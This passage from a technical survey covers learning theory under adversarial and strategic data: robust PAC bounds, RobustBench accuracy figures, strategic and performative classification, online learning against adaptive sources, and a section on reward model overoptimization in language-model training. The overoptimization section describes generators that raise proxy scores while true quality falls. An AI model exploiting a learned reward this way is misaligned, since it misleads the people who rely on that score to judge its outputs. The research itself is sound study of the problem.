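A robust classifier exists. If the learner knew θ, the adversary could lower the dot product by only 5,000, leaving a mean of 5,000 with a standard deviation of 500. Averaging ten examples brings the robust error below 1%. In general, the learner must average on the order of σ² examples to make the noise in each coordinate about as small as the signal. This is on the order of √D examples when σ is of order D^(1/4). Montasser and colleagues report that no learner can succeed with fewer than about √D/log D examples. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports that the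 gap persists for nonlinear classifiers.

The two results are compatible, because the PAC bounds cover the worst distribution and the Gaussian example concerns a single distribution. Halfspaces through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,000, so the worst-case bound for an error of 1% is of order one million examples for both ordinary and robust learning. On the Gaussian data, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning about ten, both far below that bound. The 2026 papers show that ordinary and robust learning have matching worst-case data requirements, but robustness can still multiply the amount of data needed on a particular distribution.

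### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) collects standardised measurements of robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error. Its main test for CIFAR-10 lets an adversary change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. As of May 2026, the best network in its downloadable collection, which lacks a few of the full leaderboard's entries, dated from 2024 and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. In the table, the first number in a network's name is its depth and the second is its width.

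| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, no extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020, extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023, images from a diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training therefore makes networks much more robust, and the best network loses only about one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images. But an adversary can still change its answer on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is also well below 93%, the limit that Prescott and colleagues estimate from concentration of measure alone.

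These figures are upper estimates. Croce and colleagues test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and adopt a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack. They generally exclude defences that use random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation while classifying, because these often make the attacks harder to run without making the classifier more robust.

Extra training images raised the robust accuracy of the 2020 network by 8.7 percentage points without changing its size. Larger networks need more computing power, and their benefit seems to depend on the data. Without extra images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.3 points in the 2020 work. With extra images, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 3.1 points, and the same change in the 2023 work added 3.4. The comparison without extra images starts from a different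 network, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The value of extra data is consistent with the severe overfitting often found in adversarial training. Montasser describes networks with low robust error on the training images but high robust error on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite evidence that continued training can increase robust error on new images even while the robust training loss keeps falling. The class with separate error points shows that robust ERM can fail in this way, but not that neural networks fail for the same reason. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes over adversarially trained networks reduce overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee this, since adversarial training only approximates robust ERM.

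### Uncertain perturbation sets and tolerance

These guarantees apply only to the perturbation set used in training. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained to withstand small changes to every colour value classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, so the average could mislead a user who expects fog in particular.

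Ashtiani and colleagues argue that a learner cannot realistically know the exact perturbation set. A user who wants protection against changes of length r would probably be almost as satisfied with a slightly different radius. Learning with tolerance therefore requires the learner to withstand changes of length r, but compares its error with the best robust error that any member of the class achieves against changes of length (1 + γ)r, for some small γ.

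When some member of the class has zero robust error at the larger radius, Ashtiani and colleagues need only one run of robust ERM, at that radius. They then classify each test input by a majority vote of the resulting classifier's answers over a ball of radius γr around the input, which resembles randomised smoothing. An isolated error point cannot make the vote wrong, because the classifier would have to be wrong on at least half of the ball.

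The small ball fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^D of the larger one, so the proof needs only a finite number k of points in each larger ball, enough that at least one falls in any error region of about that size. With k versions of each input, the VC dimension of the robust mistakes is at most of order d·log k, where log k grows roughly as D·log(1/γ). For CIFAR-10 and γ = 0.1, the factor of log k multiplies the bound on the sample size by several thousand.

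Montasser's theorem removes that factor and needs no tolerance. The main advantage of tolerance is now that the learner runs robust ERM only once instead of about d\* times. However, Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance.

A learner that does not know the perturbation set may still have access to an attacker who, given a classifier and an example, returns an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, whenever one exists. Montasser's result reduces the known bound on the number of attacks needed from exponential to polynomial in d and d\*, multiplied by the class's Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner predicting labels one at a time, when some member of the class is always right. It is infinite even for thresholds on the real line,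 so the bound gives no guarantee for that simple class.

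## Data that changes in response to the classifier

The adversaries in earlier sections set out to cause errors. Data can also shift because people want a particular prediction from the classifier, or because they act on its predictions. The training examples come from a distribution P, but once a classifier h is in use, its error rate depends on P(h), the distribution of the examples it then receives.

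More training data brings the error on the sample closer to the error under P, but it does not reduce the difference between P and P(h). ERM also compares all candidates on the same distribution, but each candidate h will be used on its own distribution P(h). The ranking of classifiers can therefore change, and the one with the lowest error under P may do badly once people respond to it.

### People who move to get a positive label

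In strategic classification, people know the rule and spend money or effort changing their features to get a positive label. Suppose applicants have whole-number scores from 1 to 100, with 1% of them at each score, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Coaching can raise anyone's score by up to 6 points without making them better qualified, and applicants use it exactly when it gets them accepted.

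A rule that accepts scores of 60 or more makes no errors on the original data. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 6 points, so once the rule is in use, those with scores from 54 to 59 raise them to 60, and the error is 6%. Raising the threshold to 66 brings the error back to zero, because every qualified applicant can reach 66, while an applicant with 59 can reach only 65.

The induced classifier of a rule h describes what h does after people have moved. If N(x) is the set of points that a person at x can move to, the induced classifier labels x as 1 when h labels at least one point in N(x) as 1. For example, if people can raise x by up to 6, a threshold of 66 induces a threshold of 60. When moving leaves the true labels unchanged, the error of h under P(h), the distribution after people respond to h, equals the error of its induced classifier under the original distribution P. The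 learner can therefore apply ordinary PAC theory to the class of induced classifiers.

The repair works for any linear rule that accepts x when w·x ≥ b and has no negative weights. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that acceptance is worth B to everyone and that raising feature j by one unit costs c_j. Spending one unit on feature j raises w·x by w_j/c_j, so people spend only on the feature with the highest ratio. Nobody will spend more than B, so w·x can rise by at most B times that ratio. Raising the threshold by this amount gives everyone the label they would have received under the original rule if nobody had changed their features. The error does not include the cost of changing features, which in the example falls on qualified applicants with scores from 60 to 65.

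A worst-case adversary who could shift every score by 6 points in either direction would do more damage, and no threshold would have a robust error below 12%. Applicants, by contrast, only move towards acceptance, so movement by qualified applicants helps the classifier. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) explains that strategic behaviour also differs from malicious noise. Malicious noise leaves most examples clean, whereas strategic behaviour may distort every one, but only in ways that follow from people's costs and the current rule.

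When people have already responded to a rule, a learner can still trust the features of those the rule rejected, because they had no reason to move. Balcan and Beyhaghi's algorithm requests labels only for rejected people. If the true features are uniform over a ball in D dimensions, it needs on the order of D·ln(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. This holds even when a small share of labels, roughly proportional to ε, disagree with the best halfspace.

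### How movement can make a class unlearnable

The induced class can be far more complex than the original one. Filmus and colleagues show this with a class of VC dimension 1 on the real line. For n = 3, the class has one classifier f_S for each subset S of {1, 2, 3}. Each subset has a code x_S, which is the sum of 0.1 if S contains 1, 0.01 if S contains 2, and 0.001 if S contains 3. The classifier f_S gives label 1 to the points i + x_S for i in S and to no other points, so the decimal places of each point labeled 1 encode S.

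If every point can now move by up to 1/3, the point 1⅓ can reach anything from 1 to 1⅔. This interval contains 1 + x_S for every S, because x_S is at most 0.111. The induced classifier therefore gives 1⅓ the label 1 exactly when S contains 1. The same reasoning applies to 2⅓ and 3⅓, for whether S contains 2 and 3 respectively.

| S | Points that f_S labels 1 | Induced labels of 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ |
|---|---|---|
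| Empty | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| {1} | 1.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| {2} | 2.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| {3} | 3.001 | 0, 0, 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1.11, 2.11 | 1, 1, 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1.101, 3.101 | 1, 0, 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2.011, 3.011 | 0, 1, 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.111, 2.111, 3.111 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last column contains all eight labellings, so the induced class has a VC dimension of at least 3. No point appears twice in the middle column, so the original class has a VC dimension of 1. The construction uses the same idea as Montasser and colleagues' class with isolated error points.

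Before points move, a learner can determine all of S from a single positive example such as 1.101. After they move, a positive label at 1⅓ shows only that S contains 1. With n in place of 3, the learner must find out separately whether each of the n numbers is in S. Filmus and colleagues extend the construction to a single class of VC dimension 1 whose induced class has infinite VC dimension for every fixed distance that points can move, so no amount of data is enough to learn the induced class.

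Filmus and colleagues also give a geometric condition that rules out such cases. A single formula with k adjustable real parameters must define every classifier in the class, and a second formula must define which points can reach which. The formulas may use real constants, addition, multiplication, exponentials, comparisons, and quantifiers such as "there exists a real number". Halfspaces in D dimensions qualify with k = D + 1, as do most familiar measures of distance. The induced class is then PAC learnable, with a sample size that depends on the number of parameters.

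The condition works because the induced classifier is defined by a formula of the same kind, "there exists a point x′ that x can reach and that h labels 1", and any class defined by one such formula has finite VC dimension. On the line, a formula of this kind can pick out only a limited number of separate points and intervals, and the same limit holds for all values of its parameters. The coding class for all n at once fails the condition because it needs classifiers with ever more isolated points. The general theorem gives no explicit constants, but Filmus and colleagues obtain explicit bounds when the formulas contain only "there exists" quantifiers.

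### Responses that change the true label

Some coaching raises an applicant's score without making them better qualified, while studying may improve both their score and their qualifications. The best classification rule depends on how applicants try to raise their scores.

In the earlier example, suppose that applicants who raise their scores become as qualified as their new scores indicate. Any threshold from 60 to 66 then has zero error, because everyone accepted has a genuine score of at least 60, though a threshold above 60 makes some qualified applicants work for acceptance. Setting the threshold one point lower, at 59, raises the error to 7%, because applicants with scores from 53 to 58 raise them only to 59 and are accepted while still unqualified, as are those who started at 59.

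Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, develop this asymmetry into a theory. They count an error when a person can end up at a point the classifier labels wrongly, and they ignore the effort of moving. Wrongly labelling a point 1 can cause more errors because people nearby may move to it, while wrongly labelling a point 0 does no harm if the people there can improve and reach an accepted point.

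The learner should therefore accept as little as the data allow. In the example, it can set the threshold at the lowest qualified score in the sample. Its error is exactly zero if the sample contains any score from 60 to 66, which happens with probability 97% for 50 random examples. Ordinary PAC learning guarantees only an error of at most ε.

Not every class has a most cautious member. Among axis-parallel rectangles, the smallest one around the positive examples lies inside every other rectangle that fits the data. Halfspaces in the plane usually have no such member, because two halfspaces that fit the data can each accept points that the other rejects. Sharma and Sun prove that a learner restricted to classifiers in the class can succeed for every distribution and every pattern of possible improvement if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and a most cautious consistent member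 exists for every sample with at least one negative example.

Real qualifications are less clear-cut. Shrivastava and colleagues let a person with features x be qualified with probability η(x), and assume that the same function applies after the person's features change. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and η is 0 up to a score of 40, rises linearly to 1 at 60, and stays at 1. Applicants can gain up to 20 points. The table gives the resulting error for three thresholds.

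| Threshold | Nobody moves | Moving changes only the score | Moving changes the qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70 | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |

The best threshold is 50 if nobody moves, 60 if moving brings real improvement and 70 if it changes only appearances. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the three optimal thresholds come in this order when there is one feature and η is strictly increasing. They also find that, when people improve, the rule designed for gaming is a better substitute for the optimal rule than the rule that ignores movement. In the table, the gaming rule has an error of 2.5% and the rule that ignores movement has an error of 12.5%.

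The assumption about η is strong. The training data show how often people with a score of 60 are qualified, but the rate may be different for people who have just raised their score to 60. If part of the gain comes from learning exam tricks, the true error lies somewhere between the last two columns, and we cannot tell where from data collected before deployment.

### Stable and optimal classifiers

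Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a more general framework, performative prediction, in 2020. It allows P(h) to depend on h in any way, whether or not anyone is trying to get a particular label. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A school that predicts a student will not graduate may provide extra help, which makes the prediction less likely to come true.

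The performative risk of a classifier h is its expected loss under P(h), the distribution that h produces. When the loss counts mistakes, this is the error rate of h on P(h). The classifier h is performatively optimal if no other classifier has a lower performative risk, and performatively stable if no other classifier has a lower expected loss on P(h). Neither property implies the other.

The original example of coaching shows the difference. An institution starts with a threshold of 60 and retrains on the observed scores and the applicants' true qualifications. Unqualified applicants with a score of 60 now make up 6% of all applicants and qualified ones make up 1%, so the institution raises the threshold to 61. Further retraining raises it to 62 and then to 63. At a score of 63, the shares are 3% unqualified and 4% qualified, and no other threshold would do better on these data. Retraining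 can therefore stop at 63, which is stable and has an error of 3%, although a threshold of 66 would have no error.

Retraining misses the better rule because it treats the observed scores as fixed. Qualified applicants who have moved to 63 would move to 66 if the institution adopted that threshold, but on the data collected under the threshold of 63, a threshold of 66 appears to reject them.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on the full distribution converges under three conditions.

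- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the classifier's parameters, so it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount γ everywhere.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- Changing the parameters by one unit moves P(h) by at most s in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

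If s < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining divides the distance to it by at least γ/(sβ). The stable point also lies within 2Ls/γ of any optimal point, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The stable point is therefore a good substitute for an optimal one when the data respond weakly to the classifier. The theorem does not cover the threshold example, because a count of mistakes is not strongly convex.

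For a case that the theorem does cover, suppose an app forecasts a driving time of θ minutes and its loss is half the squared error, so γ and β are both 1. A higher forecast deters drivers, so the average time becomes 30 − 0.5θ. Here s = 0.5, and retraining from a forecast of 30 gives 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. If drivers react more strongly and the average time is 44 − 1.2θ, a forecast of 20 is still stable, but retraining from 22 gives 17.6, 22.9 and 16.5, each further from 20 than the last.

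Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is also easier to check than optimality. Checking that h is stable requires only the data that h produces, while checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other classifier would perform on the data that it would produce. The institution at 63 has not observed what applicants would do at 66, so it needs to either try that rule or model their response.

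### Estimating deployed error in advance

When the response is known, the learner can sometimes calculate the deployed error from the original data. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study responses that change labels according to the prediction. If p(x) is the original probability of a positive label at x, the probability after deployment is

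- a₁p(x) + a₂ when the classifier predicts positive;
- a₃p(x) + a₄ when it predicts negative.

This resembles the correction for random label flips at known rates, except that here the altered labels are the true ones. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − a₂ − a₁p(x), and a negative one with probability a₄ + a₃p(x). Both expressions are linear in p(x), so replacing p(x) with each observed label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and averaging over the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the performative risk.

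For example, a classifier might predict heavy traffic on 400 of 1,000 roads. In the original data, 300 of those 400 roads have heavy traffic, and so do 100 of the other 600. The classifier is wrong on 200 roads, an error of 20%. In this example, a prediction of heavy traffic halves the probability of heavy traffic (a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0), while a prediction of clear traffic attracts drivers (a₃ = 0.8, a₄ = 0.2).

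1. Of the 400 roads with a warning, heavy traffic remains on 150, so 250 warnings are wrong.
2. Of the 600 other roads, 0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · 600 = 200 now have heavy traffic, so 200 predictions are wrong.
3. The deployed error is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

Minimising this estimate over a class works whenever ordinary agnostic learning does. Kirev and colleagues prove that every PAC-learnable class remains learnable under a known response of this form. They extend the result to responses that also change the features, provided that the change depends on h only through its prediction and that no example is more than a fixed number of times as likely under P(h) as under P. The coaching example with continuous scores would fail the second condition, because many applicants would score exactly at the threshold, which had probability zero under P.

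A low performative risk may still be undesirable. Suppose the same counts describe 1,000 patients, a positive prediction means the disease will progress, and such a prediction removes 90% of a patient's chance of remission. This is an extreme version of the placebo effect that Kirev and colleagues use as an example. The classifier's deployed error is 11%. Telling all 1,000 patients that they will get worse lowers the error to 6%, because 940 of them then get worse. In simulations with strong responses, the method of Kirev and colleagues reached an accuracy close to 100% by predicting a label that the prediction itself brought about.

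Their simulations also show retraining alternating between two classifiers instead of settling, on credit data with a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.48 and a₄ = 0.52. This happens because a positive label has a probability of at least 52% after a negative prediction, so retraining favours a positive prediction. After a positive prediction, the probability is 0.8p(x), which is below 50% for anyone with p(x) under 62.5%, so retraining favours a negative one again.

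A learner that does not know how people respond to its predictions cannot find out from data collected before it made any. Suppose that everyone has the same features and that a negative prediction comes true half the time. A positive prediction comes true either 40% or 60% of the time, and the learner does not know which. The training data are the same in both cases because they predate any prediction. Whichever label the learner chooses, its error is 10 percentage points above the best possible in one of the two cases.

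Kirev and colleagues prove a general version. If the learner knows each of the four parameters only to within an interval, and the interval lengths sum to λ, then for some distribution and some parameters in those intervals, the learner's excess error is at least λ/4 with probability at least one half. This is another error floor, so PAC learning is impossible when the response can be arbitrary. Their method comes within a constant factor of the floor, with an excess error of at most 2λ given enough data.

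### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

Data may change by a limited amount even when we don't know how they will respond to the classifier. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) assume only such a limit and conditions on the loss like those of Perdomo and colleagues. They allow both the training sample and the population to respond. For example, a company may test a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it on their responses, and then release it across the whole Bay Area.

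In the worst case, the test drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, so the training error looks low, while everyone else does the reverse of what the app predicts. The bounds of Rodemann and colleagues cover this case by using the lowest possible loss on the sample and the highest possible loss on the population.

Suppose m of the n people in a sample change in response to the predictions. For a model retrained on the changed sample, the bound has one part that shrinks as n grows and another that grows with m/n, which disappears only if m becomes a negligible share of n. An institution that uses its predictions to help more people therefore gets a weaker guarantee about how its model will perform on others. Repeated retraining weakens the bound further, by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The early rounds still help to estimate how much the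 population will change, because they show how many people respond.

Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records to show the size of the bounds. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. For a model refitted to the changed data, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the logistic loss on the original population exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the changes in the data for 0.29. Always predicting a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, so 0.30 is a wide margin even though only 3% of people had changed features. The researchers present this as an illustration, because the records do not show which predictions, if any, caused the changes.

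### Training a generator against a learned score

The data can also come from a program trained to get high scores. Developers of language models often use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a reward model, which predicts the response a person would prefer. They then train a second model, the generator, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained on the generator's earlier responses, but it now has to score responses optimized for its own scores.

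In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of making this selection stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

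They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The team measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The gain in gold score closely followed

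- √K(a − b√K) for best-of-n sampling;
- √K(a − b ln √K) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. The team chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at K = (a/2b)² and falls back to its starting value when K is four times as large. Early on, the generator improves by the gold model's standard. Later it mainly changes the features that the proxy rewards, like applicants whose coaching raises only their scores.

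Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the gold score. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for positive noise, so on average the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism is at work. One possibility is that optimisation leads the generator to produce kinds of response on which the proxy was never accurate.

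Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the team warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

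Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the generator on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these algorithms' win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in K.

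The 2022 experiments did not settle how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. The theory treats the quality of each response as an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ.

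1. Moving the generator by a divergence of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), however good the data are.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses suit a given prompt, about 2pM of those compared are usable at most. The best of N independent Gaussian numbers exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, so the gain is limited to about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

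The two limits are equal when K is about ln(2pM). Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence. In best-of-n sampling, that means drawing about ten times as many responses. The benefit is small because going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) by only 22%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score, and it held for both noisy and noiseless labels. The close fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory treats every response as unrelated to the others, while real reward models generalise between similar responses. The formula describes the best gain that the data can support, so it levels off where the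 curves measured in 2022 turn down. Optimising well past that point could still produce a worse generator than stopping there.

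## Sources that respond round after round

An institution that retrains its classifier every year faces applicants who have seen its earlier decisions. Online classification models such a process without assuming anything about where the data come from. In each of T rounds, the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the true label. The source may choose the next input after seeing all the learner's past predictions. Shalev-Shwartz (2008), in *Agnostic Online learnability*, gives spam filtering as an example where the source adapts this way.

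Researchers count mistakes in this setting because there is no fixed distribution, and so no true error to estimate. If some classifier in the class gets every label right, the goal is to bound the number of mistakes regardless of the sequence's length. Otherwise the usual measure is regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best single classifier in the class, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best classifier. Regret is computed on the inputs that actually arrived, even though the source might have sent others to a learner that used the best classifier throughout.

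### Thresholds against an adaptive source

The rules "label 1 if x < a" have VC dimension 1. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a learner that fits its past data can err only when a new input falls between the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0. Of the t inputs so far, the new one must then be the closest to the true threshold on its side, which by symmetry has probability at most 2/t. Over a million rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore less than 28.

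An adaptive source can force a mistake in every round. It starts with x = ½ and gives whichever label the learner did not predict. A label of 1 means that the threshold a lies above ½, and 0 means that it does not. In each later round, the source presents the midpoint of the interval that could still contain a and again gives the label the learner did not predict. Even after a million rounds, some threshold still fits every label.

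On a grid of N points, the source eventually runs out of midpoints. A grid of 1,023 points allows 1,024 different thresholds, and each answer leaves half of them, so the source can force 10 mistakes. In general it can force about log₂ N. The learner can keep its mistakes to about that number by always predicting the label given by most of the remaining thresholds, because each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Numbers stored in 64 bits have at most 2^64 values, so with thresholds on such numbers the source can force at most about 64 mistakes.

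### Littlestone dimension

A binary tree with an input at each branching point can represent the source's strategy. The source presents the input at the top, moves left if the label is 0 or right if it is 1, and presents the next input. The strategy works if every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in the class. The depth of the deepest complete tree with this property is the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes the source can force on any deterministic learner. The dimension is named after Littlestone, whose 1988 paper *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* was an early study of learners that respond to one example at a time.

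The VC dimension has the same definition, except that all inputs at the same depth must be identical. This amounts to choosing the inputs before seeing any labels, so the VC dimension never exceeds L. A tree of depth L has 2^L paths, and each path needs a different classifier, so L is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers. L can be much smaller than this bound. For example, the class of rules that assign the label 1 to exactly one real number is infinite, but L = 1 because a learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the rule.

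If some classifier in the class is perfect, Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. The algorithm keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far. For a new input, it splits them into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the dimension of the whole set, because joining their trees under the new input would give a deeper tree. A mistake rules out the group whose answer was predicted, and the group that remains has a lower dimension than the whole set had.

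Random predictions help only a little in this setting. A source that follows a random path down the tree makes each prediction wrong with probability ½, so it causes at least L/2 expected mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) shows that the lowest expected number of mistakes a randomised learner can guarantee is exactly half the largest average depth of any such tree, where paths may differ in length.

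### Arbitrary labels and hidden coin tosses

A learner needs to randomise to keep its regret low when no classifier in the class is guaranteed to fit the labels. Shalev-Shwartz gives a short version of Thomas Cover's 1965 argument for this. Suppose the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". If the source always gives the label opposite to the learner's prediction, the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two constant rules makes at most T/2 mistakes, so the regret is at least T/2.

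The source must therefore fix each label before it sees the prediction, and the learner must make that prediction hard to guess. For a class of N classifiers, the learner can give each one the weight e^(−sm), where m is the number of mistakes it has made so far and s is a small constant. The learner then picks a classifier with probability proportional to its weight and follows its prediction.

1. Let W be the total weight. By the inequality in the last step of Hoeffding's proof, ln W falls in each round by at least s times the learner's probability of a mistake, minus s²/8.
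2. If the best classifier makes M mistakes in all, W cannot end below e^(−sM).
3. W starts at N, so the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most M + (ln N)/s + sT/8. With the best choice of s, the regret is at most √(½T ln N).

Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 59 mistakes for the two constant rules, compared with 5,000 for a deterministic learner, and about 186 for a class of 1,000. The source may know the algorithm and the whole record, and can compute the current probabilities from them. It must not see the current coin toss before it fixes the label. (Under training noise, coin tosses served to hedge between targets that produced the same data, but here they keep the source from knowing the prediction.)

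For an infinite class with finite L, Shalev-Shwartz replaces the N classifiers with copies of the standard optimal algorithm, one for every possible list of at most L rounds. Each copy may update after a mistake only in the rounds on its list. The optimal algorithm errs at most L times when run only on the rounds in which the best classifier is right, so the copy whose list contains the rounds of those errors makes at most L more mistakes than the best classifier. There are at most about T^L copies, which gives a regret of at most L + √(½LT ln T).

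*Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) proved a lower bound on regret of order √(LT) but left the logarithmic gap open. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap by proving that the optimal regret is of order √(LT). Reducing the excess error rate to ε therefore takes on the order of L/ε² rounds, which is the agnostic PAC rate with L in place of the VC dimension.

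Their proof concerns a random sample from a stream whose source sees which items the sampler keeps. On a line, the source can place each new item above every kept item and below every discarded one. All the kept items then lie below the discarded ones, so some threshold covers the whole sample but only a small part of the stream. Alon and colleagues show that a class is safe from such attacks exactly when L is finite, and that a sample of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε² is then enough.

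Random label noise does much less harm than arbitrary labels, even if the source still chooses the inputs. Suppose that a classifier in the class gives the correct labels, and that each label flips with a probability of at most η < ½. Ben-David and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes against the correct labels by

min(ln N, L ln T) / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

The same denominator appeared in the sample size for training on randomly flipped labels. With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.2, the bound is about 35 mistakes, regardless of the number of rounds. If every label flips with probability 0.2, 10,000 rounds contain about 2,000 wrong labels, so the learner is far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

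### Sources that cannot aim precisely

The midpoint attack depends on placing each input exactly. In the smoothed model, the source instead chooses a distribution in each round, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives no region more than 1/σ times the region's probability under the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 the source can only choose the uniform distribution, and as σ approaches zero it can concentrate the input in smaller and smaller regions. The source may still choose each distribution after seeing the learner's whole record.

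For thresholds between 0 and 1 with σ = 0.01, seven halvings shrink the interval of possible thresholds to less than 0.01. After that, the source can no longer guarantee that an input lands in the interval. Once the interval has shrunk to 0.0001, an input lands in it at most 1% of the time.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that the regret for a class of VC dimension d is at most of order

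√(Td ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ),

up to logarithmic factors, even if L is infinite. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound for some classes. Concentrating the source a thousand times more narrowly, from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.0001, only doubles the square-root term.

The learner replaces the class with a finite set of classifiers, chosen so that every classifier in the class disagrees with some member of the set on at most a small fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. It then runs the weighted algorithm on this set. About (1/ε)^d classifiers are enough, so the logarithm of their number grows only as d ln(1/ε).

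The remaining step is to show that the source can't steer many inputs into the regions of disagreement. If the source fixes all its distributions in advance, the inputs are independent and the usual counting arguments work. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that these arguments fail when the source adapts, because later inputs can depend on earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the inputs with a larger collection of uniform draws.

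1. To draw from a σ-smooth distribution, one can draw uniform points and accept each with a probability proportional to the desired density there. Each point has an overall chance σ of acceptance.
2. With σ = 0.01, the probability that 1,400 uniform points are all rejected is below one in a million. Over 10,000 rounds, every input is therefore almost certainly one of 14 million independent uniform points.
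3. If few of those 14 million points fall in a region, few of the inputs do either, whatever the source's strategy. Choosing ε small enough makes this true for all the regions of disagreement at once.

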